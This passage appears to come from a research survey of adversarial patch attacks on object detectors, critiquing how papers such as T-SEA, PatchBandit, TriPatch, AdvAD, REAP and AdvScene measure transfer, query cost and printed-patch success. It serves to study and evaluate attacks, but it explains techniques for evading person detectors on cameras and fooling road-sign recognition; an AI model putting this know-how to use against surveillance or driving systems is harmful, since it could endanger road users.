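A new attack can look stronger than an older one because the older one had a poor training schedule. Huang and colleagues found this problem in the method of Thys and colleagues, which lowers the learning rate when the loss stops improving. A temporary plateau could trigger sharp cuts, after which the patch hardly changed. In Huang's version, the rate falls only when the loss changes by less than 0.0001 from one epoch to the next, in both absolute and relative terms. (As printed, the rule would also cut the rate whenever the loss falls, since a fall is a negative change, but it presumably refers to the size of the change.) They also reduced the patch's side during training from 0.2 to 0.15 of the person's box.

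These two adjustments account for most of the improvement that T-SEA achieved over the older method with YOLOv2 as the known model:

| Attack | mAP on YOLOv2 | Average mAP on seven unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 5.66% | 36.46% |
| Same method, retuned | 3.61% | 16.59% |
| T-SEA | 1.73% | 9.16% |

Retuning lowered the average on unseen detectors by 19.9 points, and the techniques T-SEA is named for lowered it by a further 7.4. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would wrongly credit the new techniques with all 27.3 points. The experiment does not separate the effect of the schedule from that of the smaller training patch. The result is also hard to check on another detector, because the paper's YOLOv5 figures for the retuned method are identical to those for the original, probably because of a labelling mistake.

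The rule for turning gradients into updates matters too. Huang and colleagues repeated the YOLOv5 comparison with five standard rules and measured the average mAP on unseen detectors:

| Update rule | Older method | T-SEA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 55.97% | 15.85% | 40.1 points |
| Adam | 48.25% | 19.59% | 28.7 points |
| PGD | 38.70% | 18.06% | 20.6 points |
| MIM | 33.51% | 15.43% | 18.1 points |
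| BIM | 32.93% | 19.15% | 13.8 points |

T-SEA outperforms the older method with every optimizer tested, but its lead is almost three times as large with SGD as with BIM. The paper's main comparison uses Adam, which gave the older method its second-worst result.

Cao and colleagues later compared their own attack, P3A, with T-SEA, using the same 1,000 epochs and keeping most other settings the same, so this comparison is fairer than their comparisons with other attacks. For those, they used published patches where they could and reimplemented the rest.

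A baseline is also suspect if it uses gradients and still loses to an attack that doesn't. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) searched a GAN's latent space for a patch using only the detector's outputs. Their patch lowered L-DETR's AP for people from 95.4% to 57.3%, while the gradient attacks of Thys and colleagues and Hu and colleagues lowered it only to 85.9% and 86.6%. An attacker with gradients can do everything that an attacker with only queries can, so the gradient attacks were probably much weaker than they could have been. Lapid and colleagues ran them with the default settings from the original papers.

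### Choosing the best checkpoint

Training programs usually save the patch at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint that does best on the test images inflates the result, because its score reflects luck as well as the patch's strength.

Suppose 20 checkpoints would each succeed on 60% of all possible photographs. On 100 test photographs, each measured success rate would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the 20 results varied independently, the highest would average about 69%. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble one another, so the inflation is normally smaller, but an attack tested in only one version gets none. Choosing the checkpoint on separate images and using the test images once avoids this inflation.

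Lapid and colleagues follow this rule within each run, where they choose the patch that did best in training and then test it. But they ran their attack with eight combinations of settings, and their headline figures use the best test result for each detector. On Tiny-YOLOv4, the eight runs gave an AP between 16.3% and 33.3%, with an average of 25.1%. Sparse-RS, the best rival black-box attack, reached 47.1% in the one setting they ran. The reported lead of 30.8 points shrinks to 22 for an average run. The ranking stays the same, because even the worst of the eight runs beat every rival black-box attack on all five detectors.

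### Estimating a gradient from scores

In a score-based attack, the attacker estimates the gradient by changing the patch slightly and measuring how the confidence score changes. Testing each number that defines the patch separately takes two queries, one with the number slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. Each update therefore takes 240 queries if the patch is defined by the 120 latent numbers of a GAN, and 98,304 if it is defined by the 49,152 colour values of a 128 by 128 pixel image.

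Natural evolution strategies (NES) save queries by changing all the numbers at once in random directions. Here is an invented case with two colour values and four trials:

| Change to value 1 | Change to value 2 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.66 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.60 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.80 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.74 |

The average confidence is 0.63 when value 1 goes up and 0.77 when it goes down, so the attacker should raise it. For value 2 the averages are 0.73 and 0.67, so the attacker should lower it. This saves no trials with two values, but with thousands, the attacker can make a noisy but useful update from a few dozen trials. Lapid and colleagues used between 50 and 110 trials per update instead of 240.

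### PatchBandit

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* uses NES in an attack called PatchBandit, which computes a separate patch for each image. The attack tries to lower the detector's confidence in its highest-confidence class, such as "boat". It searches for the patch's position, colours and size together.

To choose a position, PatchBandit divides the image into a grid and describes each possible location with four numbers: how close it is to a labelled object, how much it overlaps that object, how varied the local texture is, and whether it touches the image's border. It models the fall in confidence as a weighted sum of these numbers and keeps a probability distribution over the unknown weights. It draws one set of weights at random from this distribution, places the patch where they predict the largest fall, and uses the result to update the distribution.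 This method, called Thompson sampling, tries varied positions while the weights are uncertain and settles on promising ones as evidence accumulates.

NES adjusts the patch's colours at the chosen position. The patch starts small. If the best result has not improved for a set number of iterations, the program enlarges the patch to the next size and continues from the enlarged pattern.

An attack succeeds if it lowers the original class's confidence by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less, on the image without random transformations. The object does not have to disappear. For example, one successful attack changed a boat's label to "cat" with a confidence of 0.92.

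| Detector | Success | Median patch area (share of the image) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.32% | 1,079 or 49 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.92% | 177 or 8 |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.32% | 290 |

The median patch area on YOLOv5, 8.3%, corresponds to a patch 120 pixels wide in a 416 by 416 image. This median probably includes failed attacks, because patches 80 pixels wide or smaller succeeded on 45 to 50% of images, and these attacks made up more than half of all successes. The typical successful patch therefore covered less than 8.3% of the image.

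The attack stops when it reaches a query limit, but the paper does not give the limit's value. It also reports two different median query counts for YOLOv5, 49 in the text and 1,079 in the main results table. The larger figure equals 22 × 49 + 1, and the Faster R-CNN figures follow the same pattern (22 × 8 + 1 = 177). The smaller figures are therefore almost certainly iterations of 22 queries each, with one extra query on the clean image. The YOLOS figure of 290 does not fit this pattern as a number of queries. If it is a number of iterations, the attack needed about 6,400 queries on YOLOS.

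Changing one part of the method at a time shows how each part affects the number of queries. Enlarging the patch sooner cut the median query count on YOLOv5 from 1,079 to 529 and left the success rate at 77.7%. Starting with a fixed patch 160 pixels wide took 133 queries, but the success rate fell to 71.1% and the patch covered 14.8% of the image. Replacing the four-number description of each location with a simpler search hardly changed the success rate on any detector, but it doubled the queries on Faster R-CNN from 177 to 353. The description can therefore save queries without raising the success rate.

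The researchers also printed one patch for a bottle and photographed it in four set-ups. YOLOv5 called the original bottle a chair in one set-up and a television in another. With two other bottles, it still reported "bottle", at confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place. Neither of these last two results would count as a success under the rule for the digital tests.

### One patch for all images or one for each

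A universal patch is trained once, while per-image patches require new training for every image. If a universal patch takes effort C and each per-image patch takes effort c, the universal patch takes less total effort for more than C / c images. In the invented case at the start of this section, that is 600,000 / 1,000 = 600 photographs.

The PatchBandit paper claims over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than the attack of Lapid and colleagues, which had a budget of 110,000. That claim is based on a figure of 49 queries. At 1,079 queries per image, PatchBandit needs about one-hundredth of that budget for one image, and its total reaches the full budget after 102 images.

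Even this understates the number of queries the universal patch needs, because the query budget counts candidate patches rather than images sent to the detector. Lapid and colleagues multiplied 110 candidates per epoch by 1,000 epochs, but their algorithm averages each candidate's score over a set of photographs. With eight photographs per candidate, for example, the total would be 880,000 queries and the break-even point about 816 images.

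The two kinds of patch also suit different attackers. Someone altering a stored photograph can send the detector as many versions of it as the service allows. A person walking past a camera needs a universal patch, because the scene changes before a search can finish.

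## Known and unknown target models

Someone trying to evade a camera's person detector usually has no access to it, so they must compute the patch on a surrogate model and rely on transfer to the target. Huang and colleagues measured how much strength a patch can lose this way. A patch they computed on YOLOv3-tiny, using the method of Thys and colleagues, cut that detector's mAP to 1.39% but left an average mAP of 61.83% on seven other detectors. A plain grey patch left 73.11%, so the optimised pattern added only about 11 points to the effect of covering part of the person.

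The patch had overfitted to its surrogate. Any detector that finds people has to respond to heads, shoulders and legs, but each one also has quirks of its architecture and training. The gradient comes from the surrogate alone and reflects both the shared features and the quirks, so the optimiser exploits whichever lowers the loss faster. A near-zero mAP on the surrogate shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether any other model has the same weakness.

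### Reading a table of surrogates and targets

Transfer studies usually report a grid like this one, which shows some of Huang and colleagues' results for the older method. The values are mAP in per cent, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Patch computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Average of the unseen three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | (5.66) | 18.07 | 43.38 | 39.27 | 33.57 |
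| YOLOv3-tiny | 56.02 | (1.39) | 72.16 | 56.61 | 61.60 |
| YOLOv5 | 46.90 | 29.20 | (13.39) | 47.71 | 41.27 |
| Faster R-CNN | 24.53 | 14.58 | 30.46 | (8.62) | 23.19 |
| Plain grey | 67.75 | 80.69 | 81.86 | 61.75 | |

Each row shows one patch's results on all the targets, and each column shows how different patches affect one target. The bracketed figures on the diagonal are white-box results and don't belong in a transfer average. Including them would lower the YOLOv3-tiny patch's average from 61.60% to 46.55%, making the patch look stronger even though it transfers no better.

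Some targets, shown in the columns, are easier to fool than others. The patches weaken YOLOv3-tiny more than the other unseen detectors in every row, so a study with many such targets will report a better average. Transfer can also work in one direction but not the other. The Faster R-CNN patch cuts YOLOv3-tiny to 14.58%, while the YOLOv3-tiny patch leaves Faster R-CNN at 56.61%, only five points below plain grey.

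It is less clear what makes a good surrogate. *CBA* (2023), a study of aerial detection, suggests that a patch can learn only limited information from a poor detector such as YOLOv2, which may be enough to defeat that detector but not a stronger one. The full results of Huang and colleagues don't fit this well, since YOLOv2 was the third-best of their eight surrogates with the older method and the best with their own.

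*Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison, with ten patches for each of 28 detectors. Within a family of detectors, the larger models usually produced patches that transferred better. The YOLO-NAS family was unusual because patches from almost every other family damaged it more than patches computed on YOLO-NAS itself. The optimisation probably failed to find a strong patch on YOLO-NAS. Overfitting can't explain the result, because an overfitted patch should still work on its own surrogate.

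### Several detectors, or several versions of one

The direct remedy for overfitting is to train one patch on several detectors at once, minimising a weighted sum of their losses:

minimise over p: Σ α_m · L_m(p)

L_m is the loss on detector m and α_m is its weight. Suppose one pattern leaves the confidence that a person is present at 0.1 on detector A and 0.8 on detector B, while another leaves it at 0.3 on both. Training on A alone selects the first pattern, but training on both with equal weights selects the second because its average confidence is 0.30 instead of 0.45. A weakness that two detectors share is more likely to exist in a third. However, the attacker needs several suitable detectors, and each adds computation to every update.

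T-SEA, from 2022, imitates an ensemble with a single detector. It varies the training photographs with flips, crops, small rotations and slight colour changes. It also alters the detector at random in each pass. Many detectors contain residual blocks, which add a correction F(z) to their input z. T-SEA changes the block's output to

z + s · F(z)

where s is 1 about half the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 2. At s = 0 the detector skips the correction, and at s = 2 it doubles it. A pattern that depends on the exact output of one block will fail in many of these versions. Finally, in 90% of cases T-SEA covers part of the patch with a grey square, so that the effect can't depend on one small area.

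Huang and colleagues tested each change separately with YOLOv5 as the surrogate:

| Added to the baseline | mAP on YOLOv5 | Average mAP on seven unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.39% | 48.25% |
| Varied photographs | 18.47% | 42.42% |
| Altered layers | 12.54% | 39.40% |
| Partly erased patches | 6.80% | 32.54% |
| All three | 1.37% | 19.59% |

Varying the photographs weakened the attack on the known detector by five points and strengthened it on the unseen ones by six, as one would expect if the baseline had overfitted. Erasing parts of the patch helped most. The gains may be overstated because the baseline figures come from the older method before its training schedule was retuned.

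T-SEA's transfer average was better than the older method's with all eight surrogates, by 13.6 to 32.3 points. But it ranged from 9.16% with YOLOv2 as the surrogate to 47.93% with YOLOv3-tiny, so the choice of surrogate mattered at least as much as the choice of method. The paper's comparison with other published attacks uses YOLOv2.

Another way to limit overfitting is to restrict which patterns the search can reach, as GenAP does with its face generator.

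### TriPatch and pedestrian detectors

Yan and colleagues call their 2026 attack TriPatch, after the three loss terms that lower the confidence of "person" boxes, their overlap with real people and their overlap with one another. They compute each patch on one detector and test it on Faster R-CNN and seven YOLO versions from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9. Over the 56 pairs of different detectors, the average mAP is 16.4% on the INRIA photographs and 10.5% on MS COCO. The paper describes the attack as generally more effective on INRIA, but the lower average mAP on MS COCO suggests it is more effective there.

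The results for individual surrogates are uncertain because the paper's labels put the surrogates in the columns of its grid, while its text puts them in the rows. If the labels are right, a patch computed on YOLOv2 cuts the unseen detectors to an average of 0.41% on INRIA, including 1.15% on Faster R-CNN. If the text is right, the same patch leaves them at an average of 19.5%, and the 0.41% means that YOLOv2 is a very easy target. The text seems more likely to be right, since T-SEA's patch from the same surrogate left Faster R-CNN at 16.38%.

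The comparison with earlier attacks does not measure transfer at all. TriPatch's figures there are the diagonal of its grid, where surrogate and target are the same. Some of the rival figures are transfer results, however. The 39.41% for the patch of Thys and colleagues on Faster R-CNN matches, to two decimal places, an earlier result for a patch computed on YOLOv2. When Huang and colleagues computed such a patch on Faster R-CNN itself, mAP fell to 8.62%. The table sets TriPatch beside white-box results from their paper, all on INRIA:

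| Surrogate and target | TriPatch | Thys and colleagues, as TriPatch's paper gives it | Thys and colleagues, white-box | T-SEA, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.89% | 5.66% | 5.66% | 1.73% |
| YOLOv3 | 11.98% | 13.89% | 13.89% | 5.76% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 2.15% | 8.74% | 1.39% | 0.51% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.87% | 19.67% | 19.67% | 4.22% |
| YOLOv5 | 6.19% | 13.39% | 13.39% | 1.37% |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.40% | 39.41% | 8.62% | 3.08% |

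On these figures, TriPatch beats T-SEA only on YOLOv2. The two papers used different image sizes, so the gaps are only approximate. Still, TriPatch's lead over earlier attacks is doubtful even on known detectors, and it is untested in transfer to unknown ones.

For the printed test, volunteers wore a 24 cm square patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. There were 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. Yan and colleagues plot the success rates but don't give the numbers, and they describe the attack as stronger at 1 to 1.5 m. They report no results for printed versions of a rival patch or an unoptimised one.

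### AdvAD and autonomous driving

Zhu and colleagues train their 2026 patch, AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. The loss multiplies average objectness by a classification term and adds a smoothness penalty. They also erase random parts of the patch during training, as T-SEA does. Although the attack is meant for autonomous driving, the training photographs are INRIA's pedestrians, and the digital tests use two general collections, MS COCO and Pascal VOC. The MS COCO results were:

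| Patch | Computed on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | | 53.75% | 45.61% | 52.07% |
| Thys and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 25.24% | 33.57% | 37.47% |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 28.22% | 34.41% | 40.06% |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% |

SSD is the only test detector that wasn't used to compute the AdvAD patch, so the paper's average of 28.32% is mostly a white-box result. On Faster R-CNN, AdvAD is compared with patches computed without access to that model. The fair comparison is on SSD, where AdvAD leads the patch of Thys and colleagues by 5.4 points on MS COCO and 2.5 on Pascal VOC. This is evidence of better transfer, but only to one model from 2016. It also doesn't show how much using two detectors helps, because there is no AdvAD patch computed on just one.

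In the paper's trials of other combinations, adding a detector didn't always help. A patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD left YOLOv5 at 33.09%, while one trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD, without YOLOv5, left it at 28.15%. Training on all three detectors gave the lowest average, 27.65%, but left no unseen detector to test.

AdvAD also adjusts the weights of the two detectors during training. Each weight falls in proportion to the gradient of the total loss with respect to that weight, which for a weighted sum is that detector's loss. If both weights are 0.5, the losses are 0.6 and 0.2, and the step is 0.1, the weights become 0.44 and 0.48, or 0.48 and 0.52 after rescaling. The rule therefore shifts weight away from the detector that is harder to fool, although one might expect the opposite. Removing the rule made little difference, raising mAP by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

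Zhu and colleagues ran physical tests by photographing printed pictures that contained the patch and by placing printed patches in scenes with cars and people. They also rendered patches onto trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator. They show example detections from all these tests but give no success rates, so the claim of high physical success can't be compared with other results.

### Relatives, shared training data and resolution

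A detector that wasn't used to compute a patch can still be closely related to the surrogate. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, computed clothing patterns against pedestrian detectors on high roadside cameras. Their YOLOv5 pattern succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2, but patterns computed on YOLO detectors succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN. The low end of that range is no better than random noise, which reached 6.29% in another of their tests. These figures are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports 79.24% for its YOLOv2 pattern on Faster R-CNN and doesn't explain the difference.

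Surrogates and targets also tend to share training data. In their 2026 study of repeated attack and retraining, Bayer and colleagues computed patches on YOLOv10 and tested them on 21 detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. They call this a grey-box test because all the models were trained on MS COCO. Bayer, Münch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which attacks transferred better when the two models' training data overlapped more. A camera maker may train on its own footage, so tests on public models could overstate the risk to its product.

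Patches may still fail to transfer between models trained on the same data. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), patches computed on YOLOv2 succeeded only 10.5% to 13.8% of the time on YOLOv3 and did not transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, although all four models were trained on MS COCO.

Image resolution can matter as much as the choice of model. A person 150 pixels tall in a photograph 640 pixels wide is about 98 pixels tall after the program shrinks the image to a width of 416. In a driving frame 1,920 pixels wide, a person 150 pixels tall shrinks to about 33 pixels, and the patch shrinks with them. Cao and colleagues tested T-SEA's YOLOv2 patch on seven unseen detectors, whose mAP averaged 31.61% on INRIA and 52.15% on seven sets of high-resolution driving images.

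To prepare a patch for such images, they placed half of the training photographs on a blank 1,920 by 1,920 pixel canvas, so that people took up less of the picture. Padding more of the photographs this way generally improved transfer, up to a point.

Their INRIA result also shows that transfer averages can differ widely between papers. With the same surrogate, photographs and list of unseen detectors, the average is 9.16% in T-SEA's own paper and 31.61% in the later test. The cause is unknown, but the gap is larger than many of the improvements reported for new attacks.

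### From old YOLO versions to current detectors

Many published patches were trained against YOLOv2, which dates from 2017. Huang, Ren and colleagues rendered the released patches of seven earlier attacks onto clothing and tested them on newer detectors. The patches succeeded 40% to 69% of the time on YOLOv2. On the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, recall (the share of people detected) stayed between 92% and 98% with six of the seven. The seventh, a clothing pattern called AdvReal, lowered recall to 82.86% on YOLOv8 and 85.88% on YOLOv10. A pattern made for this test lowered it further, to 63.81% and 67.05%. That pattern also succeeded 89.71% of the time on YOLOv2, but recall on YOLOv12 was still 92.38%.

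Cao and colleagues found a smaller decline. T-SEA's YOLOv2 patch, pasted flat onto people, had an ordinary success rate of 73.26% on YOLOv2, 34.53% on YOLOv8 and 41.61% on YOLO11. The roadside test was harder for the older patches, which were not designed for draped cloth seen from above, and T-SEA's patch reached only 46.29% there even on YOLOv2. But the view was the same for every detector, so the view alone can't explain why the patch nearly stopped working on the newer ones in that test.

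A patch's success on an old YOLO version is therefore a poor guide to its success on a current one. A model's release date doesn't reliably predict its resistance either. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the same patch reduced mAP to 63.96% on YOLOv5, released in 2020, and to 54.74% on YOLO11, released in 2024.

Patterns computed on a recent surrogate can transfer well within the YOLO family. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) optimises an arrangement of coloured cells on YOLOv10 and covers all of a rendered person's clothing with it. Across detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, average precision was about 0.37 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than with random arrangements of the same colours. The drop ranged from 0.18 on the largest YOLOv9 to 0.51 on a small YOLOv10. However, an attack that covers all the clothing is much easier than one limited to a patch. The same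 kind of pattern lowered average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 when applied as a square patch to MS COCO photographs.

For transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another through attention, the evidence is mixed:

- As a target, RT-DETRv2 fell to an mAP of 49.91% under T-SEA's YOLOv2 patch in the tests by Cao and colleagues, a larger effect than on YOLOv8. In the 2024 comparison, the older RT-DETR had been relatively resistant to patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8.
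- As a surrogate, RT-DETR produced patches that transferred poorly in the 2024 comparison. Patterns from Deformable DETR, another transformer, succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO detectors in the roadside study.
- *Vision Transformers* (2025) tried patches designed for convolutional detectors on transformer classifiers. Success ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, but the study did not test random noise, so part of that may come from covering the image.

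T-SEA notes that its random changes to residual blocks don't carry over directly to transformers, so an attacker with a transformer surrogate would need a substitute for them. A transformer can still be vulnerable to patches even if they transfer to it poorly from other models. PatchBandit, which uses the target's own scores instead of a surrogate, succeeded against the transformer YOLOS on more than half of the images.

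### Commercial systems

A commercial product is the most realistic unknown target, but the result applies only to the version tested. The maker can change the model, its thresholds or the surrounding software without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat the experiment. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system on the road, but this is little evidence about the cars on sale now.

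*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on several commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than academic results had suggested. A likely reason is that these systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected. If a system detects a stop sign even once during the approach, hiding the sign in later frames may have no effect, even if the patch transfers well to the detector.

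## Printed patches under real viewing conditions

A car approaching a patched road sign films it at changing sizes and angles, in whatever light there is. Researchers can test whether a patch still works under these conditions by pasting it flat onto an image, rendering it onto a photographed object while matching the object's tilt and lighting, rendering it inside a 3D reconstruction of a real place, or printing it and photographing it.

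| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pasting | Whether the pattern works at all, on thousands of images | Realistic tilt and light, the printer and the camera |
| Rendering with matched tilt and light | How a patch fares on many real objects, each seen as one photograph shows it | Other views of the same object, printing errors |
| Rendering in a reconstructed scene | How success changes as the camera moves around one patch | Changing light, motion blur, printing errors |
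| Photographing a print | Whether the attack works with every real factor present | Which factor caused a failure |

Photographing a printed patch is the most realistic test, but if the patch fails, the cause is hard to identify because the paper, light, distance and angle all differ from the digital version at once. The other three tests let researchers change one factor and keep the rest fixed. Their results apply to real prints only if the simulation is accurate, which researchers have to check against photographs.

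### Road signs with matched tilt and light

REAP, the benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, a program finds four reference points on the outline and calculates the perspective transform that maps a front-facing sign onto the one in the photograph. Applying the same transform to a patch gives it the right position, size and tilt. The researchers checked every sign and corrected the program's mistakes by hand.

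The program then adjusts the patch to the light by changing each of its colour values P to

αP + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the sign's colour values, and α is the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the two percentiles on a shaded sign are 0.2 and 0.6, then β is 0.2 and α is 0.4, so black in the patch becomes 0.2 and white becomes 0.6. A flat-pasted patch would keep the full range from 0 to 1, giving it two and a half times the contrast.

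To check the rendering, the researchers photographed 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch. The colours of the rendered and photographed patches typically differed by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error may be larger on other signs, because the researchers used these same photographs to choose the percentiles. They compared only colours and corner positions, so the check does not show that a detector reacts the same way to rendered and printed patches.

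They then set up a simpler test of the kind common in earlier papers. It uses a clean drawing of each kind of sign, rotated by up to 15 degrees and placed at random on a street photograph. For the comparison, they grouped the real signs into 11 classes by shape and size, a version of the benchmark called REAP-S, and computed separate patches for the drawn and the real signs. The table gives the success rates among signs that the detector found without a patch:

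| Patch | Faster R-CNN, drawn / real | YOLOF, drawn / real | DINO, drawn / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100.0% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The simple test overestimates the attack in every case, and by the most for the smaller patches. With the smallest patch, it also makes YOLOF look much easier to fool than Faster R-CNN on drawn signs, when the two are almost equal on real ones. Hingun and colleagues' conclusion that existing attacks fail on most signs is true of the 10-inch patch but not of the largest one.

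These averages weight all 11 classes equally, although more than half of the signs in the benchmark are circular. On circular signs, the 10-inch patch fooled Faster R-CNN 98.8% of the time on drawings but 26.2% on photographs. Weighting each class by its number of real signs would change the averages from 73.1% and 39.2% to roughly 84% and 32%, widening the gap from 34 points to about 52.

Testing on drawings doesn't reliably identify the most vulnerable signs either. The patch worked on 99.9% of small diamond signs in drawings, nearly the same rate as for circles, but it still worked on 89.1% of them in photographs. On large diamonds, where the same patch covers less than half as large a share of the sign, it worked only 6.1% of the time.

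Hingun and colleagues also simplified the rendering one step at a time to find out which part mattered most. With the full rendering, the 10-inch patches left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 53.2%. Without the light adjustment, mAP fell to 39.3%. Without the perspective transform, but with the patch still in the right place and at the right size, it fell only to 49.9%. For YOLOF, the three figures were 47.4%, 30.6% and 46.0%. Light mattered more than tilt, and patches with unrealistically high contrast probably made many earlier digital results look too strong. The comparison did not test the effect of distance, because the patch kept its correct size throughout.

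In REAP, randomly varying the colours during training made almost no difference to the attack's success. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs without this variation and between 15.5% and 16.1% with it.

### A patch in a reconstructed scene

REAP has only one view of each sign, so it can't track a patch as a car drives past. *AdvScene* (2026) addresses this by reconstructing real places from many photographs. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint.

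The attacker computes a patch for one view of an object, such as the front of a stop sign. A program then adds the patch to the 3D scene using only that view. It recolours the blobs already on the object's surface and adds new ones for fine detail. It also fits a flat plane to the surface and keeps the new blobs close to it, because otherwise the patch could look right from the original viewpoint but float in front of the sign.

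The researchers validated the method on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They attached printed patches to the real objects and took an average of about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstructed scene from there. The attack targeted an image classifier and succeeded if the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted. For comparison, they also pasted a flat patch, transformed to suit the viewpoint, onto a clean rendering.

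| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat pasting | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
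| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All photographs | | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

At close range and a steep angle, the printed patch almost never worked, but flat pasting predicted a 59.85% success rate. The study measures agreement as 100% minus the gap between the predicted and actual success rates. Flat pasting still scores 93.54% over all photographs because its overestimates in two of the eight rows offset its underestimates in the other six.

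With each row weighted equally, the mean absolute error was 19 points for flat pasting and 6 for the reconstruction. The reconstruction's overall agreement of 99.30% therefore also overstates its accuracy. Beyond 3 m, the reconstruction clearly overestimated the attack, perhaps because small errors in the scene or the camera position matter more when the object occupies few pixels.

Even identical success rates within a row would not prove that the renderings behave like the photographs. If the printed patch fooled the classifier in only the first two of four photographs, and the rendered patch fooled it in only the last two of the four matching renderings, both rates would be 50%, but the results would differ in all four cases.

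The rates for steep angles are also hard to explain. Beyond 45 degrees, printed patches almost always failed at under 1 m but succeeded 66.89% of the time at 1 to 3 m, the highest rate in the table. The two rows may contain different mixtures of the seven objects, in which case the difference comes more from the objects than from the distance.

#### Detectors in the reconstructed scenes

*AdvScene* also tests hiding attacks on two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with road signs. These tests all use rendered images, so the check against photographs covers only the classifier. The study renders 2,457 views per scene, varying nine factors that include distance, camera direction and zoom. It reports attack gain, the rise in missed objects caused by the patch, because a detector may miss an object from a difficult angle even without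 the patch.

The gain was generally highest near the view the attacker had computed the patch for, and it fell as the camera moved away. It fell faster in the driving scenes, where the signs were smaller and the backgrounds more complicated. The decline also depended on which way the camera moved, because a roadside sign stands to one side of the car and the direction of movement can determine whether the camera sees it more or less obliquely. The two detectors were vulnerable from different ranges of viewpoints, so a comparison from one viewpoint could favour either.

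In further tests on classifiers, patches trained without random transformations almost always failed away from the original view. Most of the improvement from adding transformations came from rotation and changes in scale and perspective. Training with only blur, noise and image compression barely helped. Penalties for unprintable colours and roughness had little effect on the range of views in which a patch worked, but the patches were rendered rather than printed, so the test could not show whether the penalties help in print.

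### Photographs taken by volunteers

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each about 25 cm across. The patches were made for appearing attacks, so each was meant to make a detector report a particular object, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, and chose the distance and angle themselves.

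An attack counted as successful if the detector reported a box on the patch, under the same lenient overlap rule that *DisPatch* uses. Braunegg and colleagues also discarded boxes more than twice as large as the patch, which often belonged to real objects such as the bench it lay on. The table shows how often each patch fooled the detector it was computed on, first for all patches and then for those that took up less than 10% of the image:

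| Detector | Patch size in the image | Chosen label, pasted / photographed | Any label, pasted / photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | All | 50% / 17% | 89% / 43% |
| SSD | All | 23% / 6% | 70% / 20% |
| RetinaNet | All | 39% / 3% | 78% / 29% |
| Faster R-CNN | Under 10% | 7% / 15% | 80% / 41% |
| SSD | Under 10% | 3% / 1% | 53% / 14% |
| RetinaNet | Under 10% | 5% / 1% | 61% / 27% |

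Differences in patch size account for much of the large loss that printing and photography seem to cause in the rows for all sizes. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones generally covered about 2%. Among small patches, most of the gap disappears when the attack must produce a chosen label, and on Faster R-CNN the prints did better than the pasted patches. When any label counts, a large gap remains at the same size.

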